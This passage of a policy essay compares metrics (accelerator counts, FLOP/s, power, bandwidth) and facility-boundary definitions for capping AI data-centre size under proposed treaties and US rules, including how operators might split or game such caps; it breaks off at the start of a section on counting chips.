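# Choosing the Metric for a Size Cap on AI Facilities

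## What a facility size cap limits, and three tests for its metric

A size cap on AI facilities forbids anyone to concentrate more than a fixed amount of AI computing hardware in one facility. Several proposals for international agreements on AI include such a rule, or something close to it. The reasoning is roughly that building the most capable AI systems takes enormous amounts of computation, which happens in large, expensive buildings that outsiders have some chance of finding. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that data and algorithms, the other ingredients of an AI system, are much harder to monitor.

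The quantities usually considered for a size cap are the number of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI), their combined speed, the electrical power the facility draws, and the bandwidth of its internal network. These do not rise and fall together, so a facility can be well under a limit on one and far over a limit on another. Here, "facility" means the set of chips to which the cap applies as one unit. Rules differ on whether location, network connections or ownership determines which chips belong to that set.

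### What an AI facility contains

Training and running an AI model both consist almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers. Accelerators are chips that do this far faster than ordinary processors, and the best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Nvidia's H100 has become the common unit of comparison, and people measure the capacity of mixed hardware in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which are stored as sixteen binary digits.

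One chip is still far too slow to train a leading model alone. A single H100 working at half its peak speed would need about 64,000 years to complete a training run of 10^27 operations, the size at which two of the proposals discussed below would prohibit training. Developers therefore split the work over many thousands of accelerators, and most of the other equipment in the building is there to make this possible.

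H100s usually sit eight to a server. Engineers call a server a node, and a group of nodes joined by fast links a pod. Links are fastest inside a node and slower between nodes and between pods. During training, each accelerator handles a slice of the model or of the data, and the accelerators must repeatedly exchange intermediate results because each needs the others' results to take its next step. A chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data, so internal networking bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can exchange data, determines how close the facility comes to the sum of its chips' speeds.

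Nvidia's H100 in its usual server form has a power rating of 700 watts, which *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing capacity, confirms from several sources. Servers, storage and network switches add to this. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, so the building needs cooling, which also draws power. IT power is what the computers draw, and facility power adds the cooling and the electrical losses. The cooling plant is often the most visible part of the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and that the cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside it would look out of place on a building that small.

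### Speed, time and the size of a training run

People use "compute" to mean both the hardware and the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. The units are also easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A count of FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls these a stock and a flow, and converts between them with the "petaFLOPS-day". This is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second, which comes to 86,400 times 10^15 operations.

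The same conversion explains why the size of a facility matters:

training run (FLOP) = peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips average on the actual job, including time spent waiting. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate what training runs cost, and we use the same figure here.

Suppose a facility has a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s and its owner wants to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. At 50% utilisation the facility delivers 5 × 10^19 operations per second, so the run takes 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 231 days. At full utilisation, which nobody reaches, it would take 116 days; at 30% it would take more than a year. The assumed utilisation therefore changes the run time by a factor of about three, which matters when a proposal gives a FLOP/s figure without stating one. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1,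 a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The same facility would complete that in 22 hours at 50% utilisation.

A cap on facility speed makes large runs slow, but it does not bound their size, since a patient developer can wait longer. Scher and colleagues propose a limit for hardware outside their monitoring system explicitly to make an illegally large run "infeasibly slow". Most of the same proposals also limit total FLOP directly. But total FLOP depends on how the chips are used over several months, so establishing it means watching that use or auditing records. Speed is a property of the installed equipment, whether or not it is switched on.

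A cap on facility size is also an imperfect limit on training because developers can pool sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collects reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were already trained on several supercomputers working together. A cap therefore limits what one facility can do in a given time, but it limits the owner's largest training run only to the extent that linking facilities is difficult or the rule treats linked facilities as one.

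Besides training models, the hardware also runs finished ones, which need computation for every answer they produce. This is called inference, and a bigger facility can run more copies of a model or run it faster. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to limit inference too. The *Appendixes* to his 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, define an "Inference Compute Rate" as the computation that goes into a model's next output divided by the time between outputs. Aguirre notes that for a model running steadily, this is roughly the total speed of the cluster that runs it. A cap on the facility's speed therefore also caps the rate at which any model inside it can operate.

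### A reference facility of 100,000 H100s

A reference facility of 100,000 H100s, which is large but not exceptional, makes the candidate metrics easier to compare. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 set the record for a single site at about that capacity in September 2024. The record has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched, and by late May 2026 it stood at about 760,000 H100-equivalents, at Meta's Prometheus site. The reference facility is therefore now about a seventh the size of the largest site, or less.

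Its value on most of the candidate metrics follows from the figures for a single chip.

| Quantity | One H100 | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip servers | one eighth | 12,500 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10^20 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 1.58 billion, about 1.6 billion |
| Power of the accelerators alone | 700 W | 70 MW |
| Power of the whole facility | about 1 kW | about 100 MW or more |

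US export controls measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For an H100, that is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The last line is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents. The line includes "or more" because this round figure is probably low. It allows 1 kW per chip, which leaves only 300 W beyond the chip's own power draw for its share of the server, network, storage, cooling and electrical losses.

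The table does not include bandwidth because, unlike the number of chips, bandwidth has no single value for a facility. The value depends on whether one measures inside a node, between nodes or between pods, and 100,000 H100s can be connected by a fast network or a slow one.

### Caps and other thresholds

A size cap prohibits facilities above a limit, while most numerical thresholds in AI policy impose weaker requirements. The best-known threshold for facilities came from US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, and the rule that the Commerce Department proposed to implement it. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), these required companies to report any computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second whose links ran faster than 300 Gbit/s. Companies could continue building after they filed the report. Licensing thresholds are stricter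 than reporting thresholds but weaker than caps, since the operator needs permission but can get it.

The choice of metric matters more for a cap than for a reporting threshold. If a reporting threshold uses a poor metric, the regulator receives some useless reports and misses some useful ones, and can adjust the number later. A cap with the same metric forbids one building and permits another that is just as powerful. It also gives operators a reason to design their hardware around the number, which hardly anyone would do just to avoid filing a report. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as LawAI, a legal research group, concedes in its comments on a California report about frontier AI. It gives the example of a speed limit set at 65 miles per hour and not 66, but still defends thresholds. The question here is which metric to use.

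Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements or for ways of verifying them. They call a threshold "strict" if activity above it is prohibited and "regulated" if that activity requires a licence or monitoring. Three of the eight give a figure for computing speed: the treaty by Scher and colleagues, Aguirre's essay, and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The table compares their thresholds with the American one.

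| Proposal or rule | Threshold | In H100-equivalents | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^19 FLOP/s | about 10,100 | prohibited |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s | about 100 | licence |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^20 FLOP/s | about 101,000 | prohibited, as a rate of running a model |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^18 FLOP/s | about 1,010 | stricter verification of the cluster |
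| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | prohibited outside monitored facilities |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations/s | about 101,000 | report to the government |

The conversions divide each threshold by 989 trillion FLOP/s, an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, so they assume that the thresholds also refer to peak 16-bit speed. Neither Aguirre's appendixes nor Koopmanschap and Barten's list specifies a number format. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so if the thresholds referred to 8-bit arithmetic, 10^20 FLOP/s would be about 51,000 chips instead of 101,000. The conversions also treat any two chips with the same peak speed as equal, whatever their memory or network links.

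Even allowing for a factor of two, the entries differ widely, with the highest more than 6,000 times the lowest. Part of the reason is that the rows serve different purposes, and two of them are caps only in a qualified sense.

Aguirre's figure of 10^20 FLOP/s limits how fast a model may run. It limits a facility only under his approximation that a steadily running model uses the whole cluster. His lower figure applies directly to hardware. The owner of a cluster with high-speed interconnections that can perform 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Koopmanschap and Barten classify this as licensing, which seems fair.

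The limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, applies only to unmonitored facilities, and larger ones are allowed if they have inspectors inside. Scher and colleagues also limit memory, so a cluster is too large if its accelerators hold more than the 1,280 GB in 16 H100s, even if its speed is below the limit. Theirs is the only one of the three proposals that measures a cluster's size by more than one metric, and it has its own rules on which chips to add together.

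How much a speed cap adds to a limit on total training FLOP depends on how long a facility at the cap would take to reach that limit, which the earlier formula gives. Miotti and colleagues prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP, and a facility at their cap of 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than six years to get there at 50% utilisation, so the cap provides most of the protection against an oversized run. Aguirre has the same limit on training, but a facility at his cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach it in under eight months. That cap adds little protection against an oversized run, and its purpose is to slow down models that already exist. Scher and colleagues prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s four years to reach. But they also want to monitor every run above 10^22 FLOP, and 16 unmonitored H100s could finish one of those in about two weeks. Training on 16 H100s is therefore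 "infeasibly slow" at the prohibition limit but not at the monitoring threshold.

### Gaming, ageing and checkability

Whatever number the drafters write down, three things can go wrong with the quantity that it counts, and each supplies a test.

Gaming means staying within the letter of the cap while raising the computing capability that its drafters wanted to limit. Suppose the cap is 100,000 accelerators and an operator replaces each of its H100s with a chip three times as fast. The operator has broken no rule and has nothing to hide, but its computing speed has tripled. A metric does well on this test if the easiest ways of staying under the limit also keep capability down.

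Concealment differs from gaming in that the operator breaks the rule in secret, for example by declaring 100,000 accelerators and running another 30,000 in an unlisted warehouse. Better drafting can prevent gaming, which happens in the open and exploits the rule's wording. Concealment calls for inspectors, tracking of chip sales, informants and penalties, whatever the rule's wording. Whether a case is gaming or concealment can depend on the rule. Joining two halls with a fast cable is gaming if the rule measures each hall separately, but concealment if the rule counts them together and the operator hides the cable.

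Concealment is a concern even for a facility the size of the reference facility. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be hard.

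Ageing is the change in what a fixed number permits as chips and methods improve. Better chips perform more FLOP/s per chip and per watt, so a cap on chip numbers or megawatts permits more computation every year, while a cap on FLOP/s permits the same amount. Better training methods weaken a cap on any of the metrics, because they produce a more capable model from the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a facility held to 10^20 FLOP/s could after three years do what would have taken 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that thresholds have to come down over time, and LawAI likewise wants legislators to plan for updates. Lowering a cap is much harder than lowering a reporting threshold, though, because by then somebody has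 built a facility up to the old limit.

Checkability is how easily an outsider can measure the metric, what access they need, and how large their error is. The access ranges from satellite images, which require nobody's consent, to electricity records, which require the utility's cooperation, to inspections inside the facility. Error matters most near the limit. If an outside estimate has a 20% margin of error, inspectors cannot tell a lawful facility of 100,000 H100s from an unlawful one of 115,000, so the drafters must either tolerate the overshoot or set the cap lower to compensate.

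Some of the thresholds in the table are too low for the cheapest checks. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite imagery reliably detects data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may fail below that. They caution that the figure rests on a single open analysis. Aguirre's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s is ten times that level, and Miotti and colleagues' threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s is almost exactly at it. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container, and at that scale and below, a regulator has to know where the chips went when they left the factory.

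### What the metric has to track

All of this assumes that the metric tracks the capability the cap's drafters care about. Floor area is visible from orbit and hard for an operator to falsify, but it is a poor proxy for capability because operators under a floor area cap would just pack their racks more tightly. A metric can stop tracking capability because operators game it or because it becomes outdated over time. Checkability determines how accurately an outsider can know the metric's value, which is of little use if the metric measures the wrong quantity.

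None of the four candidates tracks capability perfectly even today. Scher and colleagues chose operations per second as their main measure because they judged that other chip properties, such as memory, matter less. Chip designers can make that judgement less accurate. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, AMD's MI308X has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the MI300X but only 17.8% of its speed, a typical design for complying with a limit on compute. A facility cap in FLOP/s would allow more than five times as many MI308Xs as MI300Xs, with more than five times the total memory. A cap on the number of accelerators would count the two chips equally.

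The better metric depends on which capability the cap is meant to limit, and there are at least two to consider. Training one very large model requires all the chips to exchange data continuously, so speed and internal bandwidth both matter. Running thousands of separate copies of a finished model requires very little exchange between the copies, so a limit on the bandwidth between nodes would barely slow it down. For the same 100,000 chips, a drafter worried about the next training run could reasonably want a different metric from one worried about a very large population of working AI systems.

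## What counts as one facility

Every candidate metric is a total over some set of chips, so a cap can't be applied until the rule defines which chips to count. Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents and a company has 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings. The company is 20,000 chips over the limit if the buildings count as one facility, but it could add another 80,000 if they count as two. Switching the cap from chips to FLOP/s or megawatts would not change either result.

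Common definitions of a data centre don't specify where one facility ends. The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a briefing for state legislators, describes a data centre as a facility that houses computing equipment and notes that definitions vary. For "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, it cites the International Energy Agency's threshold of 100 MW and adds that some industry analysts also require at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet. Under the 100 MW threshold, two 60 MW buildings on the same road could be one hyperscale data centre if counted together, but neither would qualify if counted separately.

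### Four boundary tests

A **location test** adds up all the chips in one building or on one campus. It is the easiest test to check, since a building has an address and a campus usually has a fence. But the rule has to define "campus", for example as a land parcel or a radius, and an operator can put its next hall just outside that boundary. The test also doesn't show whether the chips can work together.

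A network test counts all the chips connected by a sufficiently fast network as one facility. This test comes closest to capturing what makes concentrated hardware useful for training. The drafters have to choose a minimum link speed and a way to measure it. Inspectors then need to see the cables and switches, which the operator can change after the inspection.

**Ownership or use.** An ownership test adds up the chips that one company controls, but control can mean several things. One company may own the building, another may own the chips, a third may run the cloud service, and a fourth may rent the computing time. If the test ignores distance, it turns a cap on each facility into a cap on all the chips a company controls.

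A **workload test** adds up the chips that run the same job. It is the most precise test for a drafter worried about training runs, but the result can change from hour to hour, and only someone with access to the operator's logs can check it.

Real texts mix these tests, and whether they join them with "and" or "or" turns out to matter a great deal.

### Executive Order 14110

The US executive order of October 2023 combined tests of location and network. A cluster was reportable if its machines were physically co-located in a single datacenter, were "transitively connected" by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and together had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

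Machines are "transitively connected" if a chain of links above 100 Gbit/s joins them. If machine A has such a link to B and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even though no cable runs directly between them. Without this wording, an operator could argue that its machines don't form one cluster because each connects directly to only a few others.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 kept the executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single datacenter. It would have covered separate sites with a fast enough connection, but excluded clusters whose links ran between 100 and 300 Gbit/s. The department never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

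### The "networked cluster" in a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues set their limit of 16 H100-equivalents on what they call a "covered chip cluster", measured by speed or by memory. Chips belong to a "networked cluster" if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are "physically co-located";
- their inter-node aggregate bandwidth, meaning "the sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis", is greater than 25 Gbit/s;
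- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

The "or" makes this definition much harder to avoid than the executive order's. To keep two groups of chips legally separate, an operator has to put them in different places, link them only by slow connections and never use them for the same work. Under the executive order, failing to meet any one condition was enough to keep them separate.

The 25 Gbit/s figure is a compromise. It is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people are unlikely to break the rule by accident, but the drafters also wanted it low enough to hinder anyone who tries to train a model across several sets of chips, each under the limit. Copying the 80 GB an H100 holds in memory takes about 26 seconds over a 25 Gbit/s link, compared with about two seconds at 300 Gbit/s.

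The definition covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, which, read literally, includes any 17 H100s in the world. A negotiated version would need to fix this wording. The examples suggest that Scher and colleagues did not mean it literally. One is three eight-chip H100 servers that count together because they are in the same building.

The other problem is that the threshold applies to the servers' combined bandwidth. A hundred servers in a hundred cities, each with one H100 and an ordinary 1 Gbit/s internet connection, can together exchange at least 50 Gbit/s. They exceed the 25 Gbit/s threshold, although no two of them can exchange more than 1 Gbit/s. Scher and colleagues might accept that result, given their concern about distributed training, but it means that whether a group of servers exceeds the threshold depends on the number of servers as much as on the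 speed of the network.

Measuring each link separately, which is one way to read the executive order, can miss a fast connection made of many slower links. Ten parallel links of 90 Gbit/s carry 900 Gbit/s between two halls, though none of them exceeds 100 Gbit/s. A better measure would be the total bandwidth between two groups of chips.

### The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The newest text bases its boundary mainly on customers. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), companies in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In its press release,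 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions.

Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to restricted companies. Restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum of TPP over a group of chips. The National Law Review puts the threshold at 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

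This rule triggers an export licence requirement and does not cap size. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the sum includes only the access that restricted companies receive. The reference facility has over 130 times the threshold, yet it contributes nothing to the sum if no restricted company uses it directly or through an intermediary. A much smaller facility that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company is over the threshold. Its operator may still get a licence, because the agency reviews applications case by case. Data centres inside the United States fall outside the rule because their chips have not been exported.

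The agency adds up access at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which include "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", as the National Law Review quotes the rule. The lawyers' summaries mention no minimum link speed or maximum distance. The test is whether the sites operate together, and two law firms describe it differently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked sites as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the same three activities with "or" in place of "and".

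That word can determine whether two sites count as linked. Suppose an operator shares resources and balances workloads between two sites but does not replicate data across them. Under Morrison Foerster's version, the sites are separate, so a restricted company could rent 700 H100s at each and stay under the threshold. Under Katten's version, the sites are linked, and the company has access to 1,400.

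Operators will adapt to whichever version applies. Morrison Foerster already advises companies with several sites to consider whether regulators may add the sites together, and whether to separate computing for restricted customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal compliance, but it means the definition of "linked" can shape how companies build and run their networks.

Drawing the boundary around customers raises a similar question of whether to count them separately or together. Katten describes the threshold as access for "a" restricted company, while WilmerHale refers to access for "companies." Twenty unrelated Chinese tenants with 500 H100s each would have about 7.9 million TPP apiece, which is under the limit, but 158 million together. The rule does close some obvious loopholes by covering subsidiaries abroad through their ultimate parent, as well as customers elsewhere that train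 models for a restricted company or provide models to one.

An older US control, which the agency says already applied to rented computing, requires a licence if a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total compute. A tenant with 40,000 of the reference facility's 100,000 H100s would fall below 50%, although it would have more than 50 times the new threshold. An operator could also bring a tenant below 50% by adding chips for other customers. A threshold set as a fixed amount of compute avoids this, which is a good reason for a size cap to use one too.

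The drawback of a customer boundary is that the total can change without any hardware moving. Another analysis in the National Law Review (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can come to need authorisation when their use changes. No satellite or power meter could detect that change of use, so the agency relies on records. It expects a seller to obtain the foreign data centre's checks on its customers, and it presumes that the seller knows of a violation if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information.

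### Four hard cases

For a size cap, a facility's boundary must give sensible answers when buildings, networks, owners and jobs do not coincide. The table applies the four tests to such cases, each involving 120,000 H100s, usually in two lots of 60,000. The limit is again 100,000 H100s.

| Case | Location | Network | Owner or customer | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halls on one campus, separate owners and meters | one facility by campus, two by building | one only if a fast link joins them | two | two, unless they share a job |
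| One hall, 120 cloud tenants | one | one | one by owner of the chips, 120 by customer | at least 120 if tenants run separate jobs |
| Two sites joined by fibre | two | one if the link is fast enough | one if they share an owner | one while they share a job |
| 60,000 chips running, 60,000 in crates next door | all 120,000 by campus | 60,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 |

Two neighbouring 60 MW halls should count as two facilities if their owners are independent rivals, and an ownership test gives that result. The same test fails if the owners are subsidiaries of one parent or have agreed to pool their chips. Separate electricity meters don't show whether the halls work together, so a power cap applied to each meter would treat them as two lawful sites in either case. A network test is better because it depends on whether the halls are linked, but the owners could install the short cable between them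 after an inspection.

Counting all the halls on a campus as one facility avoids that problem, but it means two halls can exceed the cap together even if their owners are unrelated. Somebody then has to decide which owner broke the law. The simplest solution is probably to give each campus one allowance and require a permit for every new hall, so that the second builder knows how much of the allowance remains.

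Under the 2023 executive order, the halls formed a cluster only if they were part of a "single datacenter" and had a fast enough link between them. Scher and colleagues would count them together if "physically co-located" covers a whole campus, but their definition is unclear on this point. The law firms do not list ownership or metering among the remote-access rule's conditions for linking halls, so two halls with different owners could still be linked if they operated as a unified whole.

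**Cloud tenants.** A customer test divides the hall into 120 lawful facilities of 1,000 chips each. This is wrong for a size cap, because the operator can use software to assign all the chips to a single tenant or to itself. A workload test fails for the same reason. Location and network tests correctly treat the hall as one facility, and so does an ownership test if the cloud company owns the chips. If the tenants bring their own servers and rent only floor space, the ownership test splits the hall too. The executive order's definition would treat the hall as one cluster if its internal links were fast enough, and Scher and colleagues would do so at any link speed. The remote-access rule would count only the restricted tenants, which suits its purpose of controlling who gets the computing power but does not suit a size cap.

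The location test fails when two sites are joined by fibre, and the industry is moving towards such arrangements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026), companies are developing "scale-across" networks between buildings, campuses and regions because a single site can run out of power, cooling or space. Google intends its Virgo network to let a whole campus work as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for clusters that are further apart. Distance causes delays that more bandwidth cannot remove. But developers have already trained single models across several supercomputers, so a cap that counted linked sites separately would miss a method already in use.

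The executive order would have treated these sites as two clusters however fast the fibre was. The 2024 proposal could have treated them as one, but it kept the phrase "data center networking", and an operator might have argued that a line between two cities doesn't fit that phrase. Scher and colleagues' definition can count the sites as one based on bandwidth or shared work, and the remote-access rule can do so based on shared operation.

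A network test without any location limit can also group too many sites into one facility. Almost every data centre is connected to every other through the internet, so only the minimum link speed keeps the test from counting all the world's data centres as one facility. Transitive connection makes this worse. A cloud company with links above 300 Gbit/s between all its sites worldwide would have a single cluster under the 2024 wording, even if it never ran a job across two continents.

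**Chips in storage.** Chips stored in crates have no connections, do no work and draw no power, so network tests, workload tests and electricity meters all miss them. An ownership test counts them wherever they are, and a location test counts them if the warehouse is inside the boundary. Whether they should count depends on how quickly the operator could install them. If spare power, cooling and rack space are already in place, the stored chips are a large part of an illegal facility, but otherwise they are closer to spare parts.

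The executive order covered connected machines, so it left out chips still in crates. Scher and colleagues would include them if they were in the same place as the other chips, since their capacity figure is the sum of chip ratings, whether or not the chips are switched on. Under the remote-access rule, stored chips provide no access today, but the words "will provide" mean that a supplier who knows about a planned restricted use needs a licence before shipping them.

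### Why splitting works against every metric

Splitting is gaming a cap by dividing one facility into several that each comply. Let M be the facility's total on the chosen metric and L the limit. If the rule lets the operator divide the facility into k equal parts that count separately, each part has a total of M/k, which is within the limit once k is at least M/L. This works the same way whatever the cap measures, including chips, operations or watts.

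The reference facility would have to be split into about five parts to get under a limit of 20,000 accelerators, 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s or 20 MW. Each part would then meet all three limits, or would after removing a few chips, so combining the metrics in one rule does not protect against splitting. A bandwidth cap does slightly worse, because the links between parts belong to no single part and are not counted. Splitting can also make a facility harder to detect. If the reference facility were split into twenty parts, each would be about 5 MW, below the 10 MW above which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable.

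Splitting a facility defeats the purpose of the cap only if the parts remain about as useful together as the original was. A boundary's strength therefore depends on what an operator gives up by putting chips on the other side. If the boundary is ownership, the operator needs only a new company, which costs almost nothing unless the rule traces ownership to the ultimate parent. If it is location, the operator has to put the parts farther apart, which is less of a drawback as networks improve. If it is a slow network link, training one large model across the parts becomes much harder, so the operator gives up something the drafters care about.

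Even a well-drafted definition of a facility does little to limit how many copies of a finished model can run, because five groups of 20,000 chips can run about as many as one group of 100,000. A drafter whose main worry is a huge population of AI systems would need to limit the total number of chips that one owner or one country may hold.

For training, the safest drafting is to join several tests with "or", as Scher and colleagues do, so that an operator's chips count separately only if they meet none of the tests. The objection is that unrelated neighbours end up in the same facility. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, they would often exceed the cap by accident, since three small firms that each keep an eight-chip server in the same rented hall would together be over it. Under a limit of 100,000, this would rarely happen, so a high cap can use a much broader definition of a facility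 than a low one.

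## Counting accelerators

Once drafters have decided which chips belong to a facility, the simplest limit they can set is on the total number of accelerators. A cap of 100,000 applies regardless of how fast the chips are or what they are doing. The drafters still have to define what an accelerator is. They also have to define what counts as one accelerator, which is harder.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the criteria in US export controls to decide which chips count as accelerators. A chip can qualify because of its total performance, its performance density, or its maker marketing it for data centres. Operators can buy chips just below any threshold that drafters set. A cap on "GPUs" would also miss new kinds of chip, such as the Groq 3, which speeds up the running of trained models. Nvidia now sells racks of these chips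 alongside its newest GPU, Rubin.

### Dies, packages and wafers

Chipmakers print many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer, cut the wafer into rectangles called dies, and mount one or more dies in a package with memory. Technicians install packages in servers, and most people mean the package when they say "chip". An H100 package has one compute die, so the reference facility has 100,000 chips whether packages or compute dies are counted. Blackwell and Rubin, the two generations after the H100, have two compute dies per package, according to Nvidia's comparison of them. Rubin Ultra, the next version, has four.

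A rule that counts dies has to specify compute dies. A Rubin Ultra package also holds 16 stacks of memory, as The Decoder reports, and each stack contains several dies.

The same report puts each Rubin Ultra compute die at more than 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area that chipmaking machines can print in one exposure. Designers who want a bigger processor therefore usually put more dies in the package. The alternative is a wafer-scale processor, such as those of the US company Cerebras, which leaves the circuits joined on the wafer. The largest square that fits on a standard 300 mm wafer covers about 45,000 square millimetres, equal to roughly 56 dies of 800 square millimetres each. A wafer-scale processor is one piece of silicon, so it counts as one chip whether a cap counts dies or packages, and a cap of 100,000 chips would permit 100,000 of them.

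### How Nvidia counted its own GPUs

At Nvidia's conference in March 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Blackwell "is really two GPUs in one Blackwell chip" and that calling it one GPU "was wrong". According to the keynote transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC 2025* (2025), his reason was that the old count confused the naming of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. From then on, Nvidia would count each die as a GPU. Huang said that the way Nvidia assembles dies into packages could change from time to time, which is a good argument for writing a cap in dies.

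Nvidia followed the new convention for the rest of that year. Nvidia (2025) announced the Vera Rubin NVL144 CPX rack, and the company's technical post about it lists 144 Rubin GPUs, although the rack has only 72 Rubin packages. In January 2026, Nvidia went back to counting packages, and Nvidia (2026) describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as having "72 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs". The basic rack had 72 packages and the same peak speed under both names.

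The Rubin Ultra rack's name changed in the same way. Nvidia called it NVL576 in 2025, counting four dies in each of its 144 packages, as heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains. In March 2026, Huang called the new rack "NVLink 144", according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026).

| Rack | Name in 2025 | Name in 2026 | Packages | Compute dies | Peak speed, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | NVL144 | NVL72 | 72 | 144 | 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
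| Rubin Ultra | NVL576 | NVL144 | 144 | 576 | about 15 × 10^18 FLOP/s |

In 2025, "NVL144" therefore meant a rack with 144 dies, but in 2026 it meant a rack with 144 packages that was about four times as fast. These speeds are for 4-bit numbers, which suit running trained models, so they are not comparable with the 16-bit figures for the H100.

Under a cap of 100,000 GPUs that let the manufacturer define "GPU", an operator could have planned for 694 Rubin racks in September 2025 and 1,388 by January 2026. The number would have doubled because the manufacturer changed its definition, with no change in the hardware or the law. The next table shows what the cap permits if the drafters define the term themselves.

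| Hardware | Cap counts packages | Cap counts compute dies |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 100,000 packages, 1 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 50,000 packages, 0.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Rubin | 100,000 packages, 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 50,000 packages, 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Rubin Ultra | 100,000 packages, 10 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 25,000 packages, 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |

Counting dies removes the advantage of Rubin Ultra over Rubin, because the two have the same speed per die. It does not correct for the move from Blackwell to Rubin, which made each die five times as fast on this measure.

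The gap between the conventions also depends on the mix of chips. The CPX rack adds 144 Rubin CPX processors, which have one die each and specialise in reading long inputs. The rack therefore has 216 packages and 288 dies, so the cap permits 462 racks if it counts packages and 347 if it counts dies.

Dies are probably the better unit for drafters, since it is harder to lower the count by repackaging them. But an inspector who opens a server finds only packages, often under a cooling plate, and has to rely on the manufacturer's documents for the number of dies inside.

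### The case for a count

The argument for counting chips has four premises.

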